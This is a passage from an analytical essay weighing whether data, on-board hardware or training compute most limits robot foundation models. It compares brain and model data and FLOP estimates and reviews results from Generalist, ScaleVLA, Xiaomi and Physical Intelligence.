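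Even Nvidia, which sells AI chips, sees data as the obstacle for robots. Its robotics chief, Deepu Talla, says that computing was the main constraint for language models but that robots lack data, according to EE World's *The two problems standing between robots and the real world*. Nvidia's solution is to generate training data by simulation, which would also require many of its chips.

Chiam and colleagues argue that hardware is the main obstacle. Language-model companies train the best model they can and then work out how to run it, whereas robot makers have to start with a computer that is cheap enough and uses little enough power for each robot, then design a model to fit. They argue that this constraint limits what robots can do and is why the leading robot models have 5 to 14 billion parameters while leading language models have trillions. They concede that robot data is scarce and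 that nobody knows whether larger robot models will bring the same gains as larger language models have.

In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, the robotics company Generalist says that robotics is no longer limited by data. The company had collected 270,000 hours of data and was adding more than 10,000 a week. At 10,000 a week, it would take about 190 years to reach Yao's 100 million hours. But five months later it had over half a million hours, and if the collection kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 100 million in less than four more years.

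### LeCun's four-year-old

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information to teach a machine about the physical world. In a post on X in March 2024, he compared a language model with a four-year-old child:

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 MB per second ≈ 1e15 bytes

language model: 1e13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2e13 bytes

The figure of 20 MB per second assumes that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second. By this estimate, the child has taken in 50 times as much data as the model, even though a person would need about 100,000 years to read the model's training text.

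The factor of 50 depends heavily on the inputs. Carlsmith's lower figure for the optic nerves, about 5 MB per second for both eyes, cuts the child's total to 3e14 bytes. Language models' training sets have also grown, and 30 trillion tokens would be 6e13 bytes. With both changes, the child receives only about five times as much data as the model.

Critics of LeCun often reply that most of the data the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, so the number of bytes overstates how much a child can learn from it. LeCun answers that the repetition helps, because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs the other parts to contain clues. Critics also point out that people blind from birth learn to reason and handle objects. This suggests that a large flow of visual data isn't essential, although blind people do have touch and hearing.

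The amount of sensory data can't fully explain why no robot comes close to a four-year-old's range of skills. Generalist's 270,000 hours of robot data equal the waking lives of about 17 four-year-olds, and Yao's 100 million hours would equal those of more than 6,000. If π0's three small images are typical, a robot model also receives about as many bytes per second as Carlsmith's figure for the eyes.

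The kind of data may matter more. Generalist's recordings come mostly from devices that people wear while they work, so the model learns from other bodies' movements. A child instead learns by trying things, failing, and seeing what its own hands did wrong. The child may also have a better learning method, or a brain that evolution has prepared for this kind of learning. These explanations are closer to McCarthy's missing ideas than to a shortage of chips.

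### Is there enough computing for training?

The on-board limit doesn't apply to training, but training could run short of computing too. One way to judge is to compare the computing it takes with what a brain does while it learns. Ajeya Cotra used this comparison in her 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. At Carlsmith's default estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, and a person of about 32 has lived for 1e9 seconds:

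1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Carlsmith's main range, based on counting the brain's signals, gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP, five times the top of that range.

Robot makers don't seem to publish comparable figures. Generalist reports its training compute only relative to its own 7-billion-parameter model. A rough estimate is still possible, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If that model made one pass through the 270,000 hours, with ten sets of images per second and 800 tokens per set as in π0, the total would be:

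6 × 7e9 parameters × 800 tokens × 10 per second × 9.7e8 seconds ≈ 3e23 FLOP

With one set of images per second, it would be 3e22.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GEN-0 with 7 billion parameters, rough estimate | 3e22–3e23 |
| A brain from birth to age seven, at 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e23 |
| A brain over 1e9 seconds, at 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 |
| The same, over Carlsmith's range | 1e22–1e26 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 |
| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 1e41 |

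This version of GEN-0 may therefore have used about as much computing as a child's brain does by the age at which Zhang and Deng say children have mastered everyday manipulation. Larger and newer models have probably used more. Generalist says it has been training GEN-1.5 for over eight months. If it used 1,000 H100s, a number chosen only for illustration, at 40 percent of their peak speed, training would have taken about 8e24 FLOP.

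The comparison is weak evidence that computing is plentiful. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's wiring, reflexes and interests, so its brain doesn't start as a random network. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to set the strength of 1e14 synapses one by one, but it could contain very good rules for learning. If researchers had to rediscover those rules by trial and error as blind as evolution's, they would need 1e41 FLOP, which is far out of reach. Engineers can presumably do much better, but nobody knows by how much.

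Brains and neural networks also learn differently. A child can learn from a few examples and chooses what to try next, while a network usually adjusts its parameters over a huge, fixed set of recordings. So 1e24 FLOP might be ample for learning the way a brain does but far too little for the way today's neural networks learn.

The speed at which robot companies can use up their data is better evidence. Generalist says that its training system can process 6.85 years of recordings per day, or about 60,000 hours. At that speed it could process the whole GEN-0 collection in four and a half days, and new data about 40 times as fast as the company was collecting it. More computing could still allow larger models and repeated passes over the data. But training on Grok 4's scale would take over 1,000 times as much computing as the upper estimate for GEN-0, and it is unclear what data a robot company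 would use.

### What happens without the on-board limit?

If small computers are the main obstacle, robots should improve greatly when their models run in a data centre. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScaleVLA* with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model with 552 billion parameters that also accepts images. They ran it on four H200 data-centre chips and trained a smaller network to turn its internal signals into movements. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on several smaller models. The table shows success rates for the DeepSeek model and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

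| Simulated test | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 32 billion | DeepSeek, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 91.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO with changed objects and scenes | 29.3% | 22.8% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations per task | 45.2% | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| Two-handed tasks, fully randomised | 22.1% | 22.0% | 24.4% |

The largest model did best on every test but was still far from human level. It failed more than half the time when the objects or scenes changed, and about three-quarters of the time on the two-handed tasks. Slow inference is unlikely to explain the failures with changed objects or scenes, because LIBERO's simulator normally waits for the model's answer.

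It is also unclear how much of the gain came from size. Making Qwen 16 times larger hardly helped outside ordinary LIBERO, although another model family improved somewhat more. The DeepSeek model has a different design and training history, and it receives more than twice as many tokens per observation, so it may have learned more useful things regardless of its size.

Yu and colleagues then had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. With the charger near its usual place, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the 552-billion-parameter model and 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. With so few attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket, the robot succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts with the larger model and 5 of 15 with the smaller one.

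The large model took 384 ms to respond, longer than the small one, but the robot finished sooner with it because it lined up the plug better. Its median time was still 114 seconds, while a person does the same task in a few seconds. The charger doesn't move, so delay matters less here than in fast movements, where slow inference lowers success rates.

These results count against the view that today's robots need only a bigger computer. They are weaker evidence about what a large model could do with proper training, because Yu and colleagues kept the DeepSeek model's parameters fixed and trained only the part that produces actions, on relatively few demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model, can control robots to some extent without much robot training, but Yu and colleagues say that its repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly.

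### Can people do better with the same robot?

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, usually while watching through its cameras. If people can do a task this way and the robot's own program can't, the robot's arms, hands and cameras are good enough for the task, and the problem is the program or the computer that runs it.

Much robot training data consists of teleoperated demonstrations, which are evidence that the hardware can do the task. Yu and colleagues trained their models on recordings of people making a robot plug in a charger, so its hands can evidently do it. But demonstrations don't show how often the robot succeeds, because researchers can discard the failures.

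Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence says this matches experienced teleoperators on their first attempts with the same robot.

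If so, part of the remaining gap in this task may come from the robot's body. But the operators were new to the robot and would probably improve with practice, so their result probably understates what people can do with it. The company also ran the test itself, and it covered only one task. π0.7 did much worse with an air fryer, which it could load with a sweet potato only when someone coached it step by step.

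Robots also move more slowly under teleoperation than their hardware allows. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, points out that operators move slowly because they can't feel forces, see poorly and have to cope with delays. The model folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for Generalist's previous model and π0, and Generalist says it can work faster than its demonstrations. Some of earlier robots' slowness therefore came from their training data.

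An operator's success with a robot doesn't show whether the robot's program needs more data or more computing, because the operator contributes both a human brain and decades of practice.

### Do larger models or more data help more?

Generalist has published a fairly clean test of pretraining. The company trained one version of GEN-0 on each task from scratch and another after pretraining on its large dataset. The table also shows GEN-1, which learned each task from about an hour of robot data.

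| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 with pretraining | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Pretraining raised the average from 19 to 64 percent without a change of model. Figure also got a large gain from pretraining Helix 2.5. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

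The step from 64 to 99 percent is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had roughly twice as much data as GEN-0 but also had more compute, better algorithms and learning from its own attempts. Generalist says some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99 percent.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that GEN-1.5 could copy a short, simple task after a single demonstration, with an average success rate of 59 percent over ten tasks. With five minutes of data and ten small updates to its parameters, it reached 83 percent. Generalist hadn't designed the model for this and sees no sign yet that the benefits of pretraining are levelling off. If those benefits keep growing, robots will need much less data for each new task, though pretraining takes an enormous amount.

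Two groups have varied both model size and data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares models of about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters, and versions of the middle one trained on 12.5 to 100 percent of a 20,000-hour collection. Errors in predicting movements fell with larger models and with more data, but data made more difference. With the two smallest shares of the data, the errors eventually rose again as the model memorised its examples. Xiaomi's researchers conclude that data is the main bottleneck.

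Generalist found that model size matters once there is enough data. Its 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This is consistent with Xiaomi's result, because Generalist had over ten times as much data as the 20,000 hours in Xiaomi's comparison, and a larger dataset may need a larger model.

A larger model can also need fewer demonstrations. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the 552-billion-parameter model succeeded in 87.8 percent of one set of LIBERO tasks after ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model needed 50 to reach 85.6 percent. Earlier training on robot data can make up for smaller size. A version built on π0.5, a far smaller model already trained on a lot of robot data, plugged in the charger 8 times out of 10, almost as often as the 552-billion-parameter one.

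Prediction errors are weak evidence for either conclusion. Bukhari and colleagues found that π0.5's errors could vary twentyfold without affecting its success rate. Yu and colleagues found similar errors for two models, although one plugged in the charger 4 times out of 10 and the other 9. Success rates on real robots are better evidence, and they support the value of more data more clearly than that of larger models.

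More data may still be a slow way to become reliable. Generalist describes the prediction error L after training on D recorded movements with a power law:

L = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is four times as much if α is 0.5 but about 1,000 times if α is 0.1. Talla says a warehouse vehicle needs to work 99 to 99.9 percent of the time and a self-driving car at least 99.9999 percent. GEN-1 reaches 99 percent on its best tasks, the bottom of the warehouse range.

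Even confirming such reliability takes a long time. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million successes in a row. At 12 seconds per box, one robot would have to fold boxes nonstop for 14 months. Testers could shorten this by using more robots, but not by using faster chips.

Nobody seems to have published the most informative experiment, which would compare a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to a small one, both trained on all of Generalist's recordings. Yu and colleagues had a very large model but little robot data. Generalist had a lot of data, but says only that its largest GEN-0 models have 10 billion parameters or more. If the larger model in such an experiment clearly beat the small one, that would be strong evidence for Chiam and colleagues' view, since Thor is far too slow for a model of that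 size.
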